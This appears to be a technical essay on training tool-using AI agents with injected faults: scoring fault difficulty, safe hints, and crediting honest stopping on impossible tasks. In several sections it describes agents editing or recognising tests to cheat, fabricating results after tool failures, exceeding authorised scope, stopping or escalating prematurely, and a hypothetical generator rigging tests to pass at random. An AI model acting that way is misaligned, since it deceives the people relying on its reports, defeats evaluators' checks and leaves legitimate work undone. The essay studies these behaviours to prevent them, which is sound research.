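The right-hand side is the best achievable success rate in the strict sense. A safe hint can't raise the worst-case success rate above it, so it can't make an unrecoverable fault look recoverable. But the designer has to measure the hinted agent in every version. In fault D, the advice "always refund $84" works in the version where the lamp cost $84, so testing only that version would miss that the advice fails when the lamp cost $48.

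| Fault | Hint | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | If one lookup stays down, try another | Yes | The advice doesn't depend on hidden facts |
| B | The lookup by email returns the same order | Yes | The agent could call it and find out |
| D | The lamp cost $84 | No | No tool reveals the price |
| D, with a payment record and a shop rule added | Payment records settle disputes about prices | Yes | The agent can read the rule |
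| E | The refund did not go through | No | No tool shows whether it did |

The agent must also be able to obtain the fact before it matters. If a tool reveals the correct price only after the agent has issued the refund, a hint that gives the price in advance is unsafe. Jin and colleagues instructed authors to make every necessary rule public or discoverable before any irreversible decision.

An unfair fault can still score well when the hint obeys the rule. Under fault F, where the order names another buyer, the hint "ignore the name on the record" contains only strategy, yet it would raise a careful agent's success rate from near zero. As with regret, the designer still needs a judge to identify unfair faults.

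### Enforcing the rule

The audit by Jin and colleagues suggests that telling a model not to rely on hidden facts isn't enough. A more reliable approach is to keep those facts from the hint writer. In SPADE, the hint writer reads the environment's source code, including its hidden state. A hint writer for tool faults could instead receive only the task, the tools' documentation and the responses the agent could obtain. Under fault D it would see $48 everywhere, like the agent, and would have nothing useful to add. But it might also miss a way to recover from a difficult fault, which would then get no credit.

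The designer can also run the paired test described earlier on each hint, replaying the hint unchanged on a version of the task with a different hidden fact. Under fault D, the hint that the lamp cost $84 leads the agent to the wrong refund when the lamp really cost $48.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a partial remedy that needs no second version. It trains a model to write hints for questions, and reduces the reward for a hint if the successful answers it produces would have been unlikely without it. For a valid hint, the reward is

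$$R = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\max(\rho, 0)}{T}\right)$$

where $s$ is positive only if the hinted attempts include both successes and failures, $\rho$ measures how much the successes rely on the hint, and $T$ sets how sharply the reward falls as reliance grows. The purpose is to favour hints whose successes carry over to attempts without them.

For tool faults, the same factor could reduce the emulator's reward. Under fault D, a hinted agent reads $48 and refunds $84, which it would almost never do without the hint, so reliance on the hint is high and the reward is small. Under fault B, the successful rollouts call the lookup by email, which the agent sometimes does without a hint, so the reward is reduced less.

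However, when a hint prompts the agent to use a useful skill it has never shown, that also looks like heavy reliance on the hint. In the earlier example, a lookup starts reporting prices in cents, and a help page explains the change. If the agent never reads help pages unprompted, every success with the hint looks unlikely without it. The fault would then score almost as low as fault D, although the agent could recover by reading one page.

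## Scoring faults by the agent's success rate

Hints and antagonists both need extra rollouts. An agent in training already attempts each faulty task several times, so the designer knows how often it passes, and the cheapest way to score a fault uses nothing else. If the agent passes with probability $p$, the fault's learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

The score is zero if the agent always passes or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent passes half the time. SPADE's success band works on the same principle. The table shows the score for three faults in the refund example.

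| Fault | Agent's success rate | Learnability | Chance that eight rollouts include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one timeout | 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| B: one lookup stays down | 0.3 | 0.21 | 94% |
| C: every lookup stays down | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0% |

An emulator that tries each fault once would get advantages of about −0.12 for A, +1.28 for B and −1.16 for C. Once the agent passes A every time and B 80% of the time, the advantages become −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71. Training therefore keeps making B more likely and C less likely. By then, regret against an antagonist that hadn't improved would have favoured C.

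### Why intermediate success rates suit group-relative training

A group of $G$ rollouts gives no learning signal if all of them pass or all fail, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no way of choosing tasks can create a signal where $p$ is zero. In a group of two, the chance of a mixed result is $2p(1-p)$, twice the learnability. Larger groups are more likely to give a mixed result. With eight rollouts, the chance is 99% at a success rate of 0.5 and 83% at 0.2 or 0.8, the ends of the range that *DRIFT* (2026) treats as medium difficulty.

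*GenEnv* gives a proof that when an update subtracts the average score from each rollout's score, its average squared size is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Group-relative training also divides by the standard deviation, so the squared advantages in any group with both passes and failures average 1, whether one rollout in eight passed or four did. The math is therefore a strong reason to avoid success rates of 0 and 1, but only a weak reason to aim for exactly one half.

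### What Rutherford and colleagues found

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) popularized the score, which it credits to Tzannetos and colleagues. The paper interprets $p$ as the chance that the agent has a success to learn from and $1-p$ as the most the agent could still improve.

Their main finding was that common estimates of regret don't track what an agent can learn. They scored 2,500 simulated robot-navigation courses, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always completed. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it gave high scores to courses the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent predicted its own score badly because it could see so little of each course.

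Their alternative generates thousands of random courses, runs the agent on each, and keeps those with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on a mixture of kept and new random courses. The resulting agents did about as well as agents trained by other methods on average over all solvable courses, and clearly better on each agent's own worst courses.

The researchers also selected courses by $1-p$, the plain reward for failure. This did as well as learnability when they allowed only solvable courses, but badly without that restriction because it favoured impossible ones. The result matters for tool faults because it is good evidence that a solvability check can make a reward for failure work. However, the program was choosing among random courses, so the experiment did not test the check against a trained generator that might exploit its gaps.

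### A simulator with a target success rate

*GenEnv* trains a language model to write tasks that the agent passes about half the time. The model, called the simulator, writes a batch of variations on a task. The agent attempts them, and its success rate $\hat p$ over the batch determines the simulator's reward:

$$R = e^{-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward falls on either side of one half. The researchers then fine-tune the simulator to imitate its own past tasks, giving each a weight proportional to $e^R$. Since $R$ lies between 0 and 1, these weights differ by a factor of at most 2.7, so an impossible batch would keep at least 37% of the weight of an ideal one. The real protection is a filter, which excludes any batch with a success rate below 0.4 or above 0.6 from the simulator's training.

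The filter applies to the batch as a whole. If a batch has two tasks that the agent always passes and two that nobody could pass, its average success rate is one half, so it gets the full reward even though the agent can't learn anything from any of the tasks.

A second theorem in the paper bounds the chance that noise puts two kinds of task in the wrong order. Even when one is ideal and the other impossible, the bound is below 100% only with at least 25 rollouts of each. The true risk is much smaller, and with eight rollouts the ideal task would look as bad as the impossible one less than 1% of the time.

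The trained 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 53.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the original model. To measure the effect of training the simulator, the researchers also ran a version whose simulator kept writing new tasks but never learned from the agent's results. The full method scored 12.3% higher than this version. The agent's success rate on simulated tasks started at 14% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, even as the tasks required longer responses.

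None of these tasks involved injected tool faults. On the two benchmarks with the largest gains, the researchers tested each step or turn separately, so the results give little evidence of whether an agent can recover over several steps.

### Giving no credit for zero success

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one model write short Python puzzles and solve them. The puzzle-writing role earns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and otherwise earns 1 minus the success rate. With $n$ attempts, its average reward is

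$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

which for eight attempts peaks at a success rate of about 26%. Running the program supplies the correct answer, so every puzzle is winnable, and a zero means only that the solver never found the answer.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar reward to bugs in real software. The same model introduces the bugs and tries to repair them. If a fraction $s$ of the repairs succeed, the bug earns $1 - 1.8s$, except that it earns −0.8 when all repairs fail or all succeed. A bug that fails the validity checks earns −1. For valid bugs, this reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it ranks them in the same order. The −0.8 penalty matters only when comparing valid bugs with invalid ones.

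The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. However, Wei and colleagues tried a reward based only on the validity checks, not on the repairs, and it did almost as well. They suggest that a single noisy success rate gives the bug-writing role too little information about what made a bug hard. They also argue that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste computing time but do no harm.

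Other comparisons give conflicting results about the best target success rate. In *SPICE* (2025), where a model writes questions from documents, a reward based on the variance of the solver's results gave an average score of 44.9 on reasoning tests, against 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward. But when *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) changed Absolute Zero's reward to peak at one half, final accuracy fell by 2%. These experiments used reasoning questions, not tool faults.

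### Predicting the success rate

Measuring success rates is slow when one rollout takes tens of minutes, as it can in software repair. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replace most of the rollouts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Their method works as follows:

1. A generator writes a large set of tasks, and a solver attempts each one several times.
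2. The researchers label a task useful if the solver passes it one, two or three times in eight. (For software bugs, they use one or two times in three.)
3. A frozen copy of the generator reads each task, and the probe learns to predict the label from its activations.
4. The generator trains on the probe's predictions, with a fixed penalty for invalid tasks and no further rollouts.

The probes were only slightly better than guessing, with balanced accuracies of 59% to 66%, where chance is 50%. Even so, using them raised the share of useful tasks from 10% to 20% on code puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter solver. Training the generator on real rollouts raised it only to 14% and took more than twice as many rollouts. For software bugs in unfamiliar projects, the share also rose from 10% to 20%, in a single training run.

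The code puzzles also became less varied. After training, about 74% concerned sorting and ordering, up from 32%. Using the lower of two probes' predictions reduced this to 69% but also lost some of the gain. The solver stayed fixed in these experiments, whereas an agent in training would soon make the probe's labels outdated, so a designer would have to collect new rollouts regularly.

### The coin-flip objection

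If the money has moved in half of all attempts under fault E, the timed-out refund, every agent passes half the time. The fault therefore gets the highest possible learnability, 0.25, although no skill can raise the pass rate.

| Fault | Agent's success rate | Learnability | Average reward under Absolute Zero's rule, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at first | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| B after more training | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
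| E at any time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Rewarding the emulator for learnability favors fault E from the start. Absolute Zero's rule favors B at first, then E as the agent improves. A probe wouldn't help because it is trained on the same success counts.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same result. This excludes a fault E whose hidden fact changes between attempts. Zhao and colleagues enforce a similar rule by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ, though a program that tosses a fair coin would pass that check half the time.

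Wei and colleagues describe a version that would pass even a perfect check. A bug-writing model that can edit the tests could write one that passes at random, at whatever rate earns the most reward. If it computed the random number from the text of the repair, the same repair would always get the same result, but different repairs would pass or fail by chance. A tool emulator could do the same by returning the true price only when the conversation so far has an even number of characters. Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical strategy and don't report a model discovering it. They advise basing the generated tasks on varied real material and stopping the generator from moving far from its original behaviour.

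Comparing the agent's average score with that of a second agent that has no extra information would reveal the coin flip, because the two averages would differ only by noise.

Fixing the hidden fact for a whole group of rollouts only partly helps. An agent that repeats the refund half the time passes half its attempts in either version. Once it always repeats the refund, it passes every attempt in one version and none in the other, so both score zero. The emulator then gets no reward for producing this fault, even though the agent may have settled on a habit that pays some customers twice.

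Another remedy is to reward improvement. Research on exploration has a similar problem, known as the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for finding unexpected things gets stuck watching random noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) avoids this by rewarding learning progress, since an agent can't get better at predicting noise. Fault E would earn nothing over time under such a reward, because the agent's success rate stays at one half. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) found that choosing among 256 tasks by learning progress worked better than choosing those of intermediate difficulty, though the tasks weren't tool faults.

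However, progress is hard to measure from small groups of rollouts. Under fault E, the success rates of two sets of eight rollouts differ by 20 percentage points on average by chance. Rewarding the size of the change regardless of direction would also reward that noise, so the designer should count rises as positive and falls as negative and let them cancel over many measurements.

### Recoverable faults that score zero

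The opposite error is to discard a fault worth learning from. If the agent never reads help pages, the lookup that switches to prices in cents gets the same success rate as a total outage. Testing with a stronger solver or a safe hint could show that the lookup fault is recoverable.

With fewer rollouts, a fault the agent can survive is more likely to show no successes. If the agent survives a fault 20% of the time, four rollouts will all fail in 41% of measurements ($0.8^4$). In another 15%, exactly two of the four will succeed and the fault will get the maximum score. Eight rollouts reduce the chance of no successes to 17%. In those cases, a good bug with a 20% success rate would still receive the −0.8 penalty under the reward used by Wei and colleagues.

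Zhao and colleagues limit the damage by keeping every valid puzzle, whatever reward it earned, and drawing on these when a batch has too few new ones. A similar collection of tool faults would also need a solvability check, because impossible faults would accumulate in it.

A low success rate may also have nothing to do with difficulty. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used learnability to choose which game worlds a language model should build on. They warn that agents may ignore a world's goal and collect easier rewards instead, which makes the goal look too hard, so they added a large bonus for reaching it. A tool-using agent that gets partial credit for routine steps could do the same, so the designer should check whether the agent attempted the recovery.

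### What a positive score guarantees

If the measured score is above zero, the agent passed the grader at least once and failed at least once. The pass shows that the fault is winnable but, like a single success by a reference solver, doesn't show that any policy can reach the required success rate $\lambda$.

The score also doesn't show that the fault is fair. Under fault F, the order names another buyer, but the grader still expects the refund. If the agent ignores the name in half its rollouts, the fault gets the maximum score of 0.25. Those careless rollouts are the ones that pass, so training makes the agent more careless. A grader that makes random mistakes can also raise the score, because the agent may appear to complete a task only sometimes when it always does. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that unreliable tests and poorly specified tools can corrupt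 every rollout collected in a generated environment. The designer therefore has to check that a fault is fair before scoring its difficulty.

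## Impossible faults and when the agent should stop

Plain outages such as fault C, where every lookup is down, are worth keeping in training, even though most of the remedies so far try to keep impossible faults out. An agent that has seen only recoverable faults has never had a reason to stop.

### The grader decides whether an outage is fair

The shop's current grader accepts only a refund of $84. An alternative grader could have information on which episodes are impossible and give credit for an honest report.

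| What the agent does under fault C | Only completion counts | Correct stopping earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the outage and stops | 0 | 1 |
| Refunds a wrong, made-up amount | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses $84 and refunds it | 1 | 0 |

Under the present grader, an honest report scores the same as a made-up refund, and a lucky guess scores higher than either. If one rollout in eight guesses $84, group-relative training gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives the other seven −0.38 each, including any that reported the outage, so training discourages honest reporting.

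Credit for stopping also changes the emulator's reward. Suppose the agent reports the outage in 80% of its rollouts and makes up a wrong amount in the rest. An emulator rewarded for the agent's failures averages 1.0 on fault C under the present grader but only 0.2 under the alternative, and less as the agent improves. It can still make the agent fail with fault D, where every source shows $48, because the agent sees no reason to stop.

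Graders can easily mistake a correct refusal for a failure. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-examined agent runs that three annotators had labelled using reference answers. In four of them, the agent had rightly refused to book an occupied calendar slot or to cancel an event that didn't exist. The annotators marked these runs wrong because the reference answers were written as if the action had happened.

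The opposite mistake is to reward doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* points out that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because leaving the records unchanged counts as success on many of them. A grader that gives credit for stopping therefore has to check both the records and what the agent reported.

### What agents do when tools fail

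*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, from November 2026, measures how often agents make up results after real tool faults. Its test environment has a real file system with enforced permissions, working databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault into 30 tasks and tested four agents, for a total of 2,100 runs with faults. They classified each run as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported result stated as fact) or an honest failure, which also includes runs with no answer.

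Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the kind of fault mattered more than the model.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete results | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. To confirm that the content of the response caused such errors, the researchers changed only what the same call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable.

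Every task was designed with a way to recover, so these agents technically always had an honest option. Denied permission came closest to an impossible fault, since few agents got past it, and those that failed mostly did so honestly. But the environment normally stopped agents from changing file permissions, and when the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Whether an agent should stop can therefore depend on what it is allowed to repair.

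Asking agents to be honest helped only when they could see the problem. A short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values cut fabrication from 15% to 6% after denied permissions. After incomplete results, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it.

Some fabrication comes from the software around the model. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because the software let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then ended the run before making the call. A developer should fix such flaws before trying to train the behaviour away.

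An agent can also reach the right final state without justification, as some airline agents did in *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* after the lookups they needed failed. The paper's method, APIFault, audits everything the agent does after the first such failure. It counts a change as supported only if the necessary information came from a successful tool response or was something the rules allow the user to supply. Policies that made the agent stop, hand over to a person or get fresh verification reduced unsupported changes, but left more work for people or backup systems.

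### Cheating on impossible tests

The best-known evidence on tasks that no honest agent can pass comes from coding. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

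On tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On smaller, self-contained problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. On the self-contained problems with conflicting tests, its cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one.

The researchers also let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a person. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, this cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A tool-using agent could have a similar option, though these results concern faulty tests rather than faulty tools.

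Newer models may behave very differently. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That test measures overstepping, which is related to fabrication but distinct from it.

### Does training on impossible tasks cause this?

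None of those experiments involved training the agents, so they can't show that impossible training tasks cause fabrication or cheating. The evidence on the effects of training comes mostly from coding and mathematics.

*Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write fast programs for graphics processors. In early experiments, smaller models often cheated, for example by copying the reference program they were supposed to replace. *Kevin* explains that when a model can't write a correct program, the cheating attempts are probably the only ones that earn a reward, so training strongly reinforces them. Training would reinforce the lucky refund under fault C in the same way.

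In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a grader that the model could fool. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost 100% of the time by the end. These models also behaved worse on separate tests of misconduct, such as whether they would frame a colleague. As a control, they trained models in the same environment with the loopholes closed, and those models didn't cheat.

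Training can cause cheating, but the experiment varied the grader's loopholes, not whether the tasks were possible. The prompts also included hints about the shortcuts, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a model would find them unaided. For tool faults, this implies that an impossible episode is most dangerous when some dishonest action can still pass.

Training can reduce honest refusal even when it includes no impossible tasks. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said it didn't know the answer to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training, and to 8% afterwards.

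The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave full credit for admitting ignorance on those. The refusal rate on the same set rose to 85%, while accuracy on a standard set of answerable school problems fell from 90% to 85%. The model also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the model might have been refusing factual questions whether or not they were answerable.

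The most direct evidence on tools comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI trained the model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including some with tools that were disabled or returned error codes, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. With broken browsing tools, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The high cheating rates that Zhong and colleagues later found in GPT-5 also suggest that learning to admit one kind of failure doesn't fully carry over to another.

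### BENCH2ROBUST's impossible scenario

Chen and colleagues included impossible episodes when they trained agents on tool faults. In this BENCH2ROBUST scenario, the program blocks every tool path that could complete the task for the whole episode. The agent should then escalate, which means handing the customer over to a person. The first three training phases had no impossible episodes, but they made up 10% of the fourth phase and 25% of the fifth.

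The agent got no reward for escalating correctly. Chen and colleagues explain that the existing graders don't credit it, and that they didn't add a reward themselves because it might encourage agents to stop too early. The worry is reasonable, since in one of their examples the untrained agent transferred a customer immediately after a lookup returned a garbled response, without trying the lookup by email.

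The agent escalated in 23.7% of episodes before training included the impossible scenario and in 33.3% during the later phases. Chen and colleagues report these rates only as a check on training progress, since they don't measure whether escalation was correct. Some increase would be desirable once a tenth to a quarter of episodes had no solution, but the increase could also reflect more premature transfers.

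The agent can't have learned correct stopping directly from the reward, which may even have discouraged it. Each group's eight fault-free and eight faulty rollouts were compared with the same average. Suppose five fault-free rollouts complete the task, three fail, all eight faulty ones are impossible, and no rollout gets partial credit. An honest escalation then has an advantage of −0.67, the same as a fabricated answer. The reward could encourage stopping indirectly, because agents lose partial credit if they repeat the same call too often. The agent's prompt also included an instruction to transfer the customer after exhausting retries and alternatives, which could explain the rise even if the agent never learned to judge when to stop.

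### When giving up pays

Chen and colleagues' worry about premature stopping can be made precise. Suppose a fraction $q$ of episodes is impossible, the agent can't tell which, and correct stopping earns 1. If the agent tries, it completes a solvable episode with probability $p$. Always stopping earns $q$ on average, and always trying earns $(1-q)p$. Stopping therefore pays better if

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

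An agent that completes half the solvable episodes should give up on every episode once more than a third of them are impossible. This threshold is lower for weaker agents.

| Success rate on solvable episodes | Share of impossible episodes above which giving up pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

With the recovery memory in its prompt, as during training, BENCH2ROBUST's untrained agent passed 36.9% of held-out tasks under faults. If a quarter of episodes had been impossible and correct stopping had earned full credit, always trying would have earned about 0.28, only slightly more than the 0.25 for always stopping. Without the memory, the agent passed only 20.1%, so always trying would have earned about 0.15 and always stopping would have been clearly better.

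The problem gets worse if the emulator chooses the share of impossible episodes, $q$. An emulator that earns 1 minus the agent's score does best by setting $q$ exactly at the threshold, where always trying and always stopping score the same. With $p = 0.5$, it would make a third of episodes impossible, and the agent would score one third with either strategy. At any other share, the agent could score higher by always using the better of the two. The designer should therefore fix the share instead of letting the emulator learn it.

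Song and colleagues tested several shares of unanswerable problems. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the calculation, both models should have refused everything if they couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. They still answered many correctly, so they had evidently learned to tell them apart to some extent. Too few unanswerable problems can also fail to teach refusal. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but refused about 90% of the time when 30% were.

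A smaller reward for stopping makes giving up less attractive, but the designer still has to decide which stops to reward. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which concerns reasoning rather than tools, gives every stop the same fixed reward and adjusts the size of that reward to control how often the model abstains. With tool faults, a reward of 0.3 for any stop would teach the agent to abandon recoverable faults that it survives less than 30% of the time. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a refusal reward based on 1 minus the model's estimated success rate on each question, adjusted if the model refuses too much or too little. If the agent survives a recoverable fault 30% of the time, the reward for refusing would be 0.7 before any adjustment. That may suit an agent that has to avoid wrong answers, but it would discourage an agent from practicing on the faults it is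 being trained to survive.

### Making credit for stopping safe

To reward only correct stops, the grader needs labels showing which episodes are impossible. The safest source for these labels is the program that creates the episodes, because it can block every known route and record that it did so. If an emulator labels its own faults, it could mislabel a recoverable fault as impossible, and the agent would then be failed for recovering.

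*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) automates the labelling. Its method runs several agents on a task, finds the tools that every successful run used, and removes those tools. In the refund example, if some runs looked up the order by number and others by email, only the refund call would be common to all, and removing it would make the task impossible. But if every successful run happened to use the order number, the method would remove that lookup too. Any episode in which it removed only that lookup would be labelled impossible even though the lookup by email still worked, and the grader would reward the agent for giving up.

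Labels need checking even when the designer made the task impossible on purpose. Song and colleagues reviewed a sample of problems that a model had rewritten to be unanswerable, and about 13% didn't qualify. Zhong and colleagues ran both the original solution and an unchanged program against their altered SWE-bench tests, and removed tasks that either one passed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded another 54 of the 348 tasks with one changed value and 66 of the 348 with conflicting tests because their altered test files were broken.

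The share of impossible episodes should also start low, while the agent is weak, and stay below the give-up threshold for its current success rate. Ten percent is a sensible starting point, since that share restored most refusals in three of the four models that Song and colleagues trained. Chen and colleagues' schedule also includes a useful precaution: it ends training if the agent keeps escalating too often.

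More important still, the agent needs signs that distinguish a lasting outage from a brief one. Suppose certain signs appear in every impossible episode but in only a fraction $f$ of solvable ones, and the agent still completes solvable episodes with probability $p$ after seeing them. Stopping then pays better if

$$q > (1-q)\,f\,p$$

With 10% of episodes impossible and $p = 0.5$, the agent should stop if the signs appear in fewer than 22% of solvable episodes. For fault C, both lookups could return the message that the order service is offline until tomorrow. The emulator must not be able to write that message when the next call would work.

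*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates obstacles visible at the start from those the agent discovers only while working. Removing a tool from the agent's list creates the visible kind, but most outages appear only when a call fails. *AgentAbstain* (2026) makes the same point about tool use and adds that recognising the problem after an irreversible action is too late. It pairs tasks on which the agent should act with tasks on which it should abstain, and scores the two together. If a designer gave credit only when the agent got both tasks right, an agent that always stopped would earn nothing.

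The grader can apply a similar safeguard within a single episode. Under fault C, it could require the agent to try both lookups, issue no refund and tell the customer which service is down. An agent that stopped after the first failed lookup would get no reward, since under fault B the second lookup would find the order. The grader should require only the calls that could change the decision, or the agent will learn to retry dead tools for credit.

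Giving agents a way to exit can make some of them stop too early, even if exiting earns no reward. *Harness as a Language* (2026) found that, on everyday app tasks, agents told about a command for declaring failure wrote it into branches of their programs. Some then triggered it before doing any substantial work, and an estimated 1% or so of tasks were lost this way. A designer should therefore track stops on solvable episodes separately from stops on impossible ones, because an increase in either can raise the overall escalation rate.
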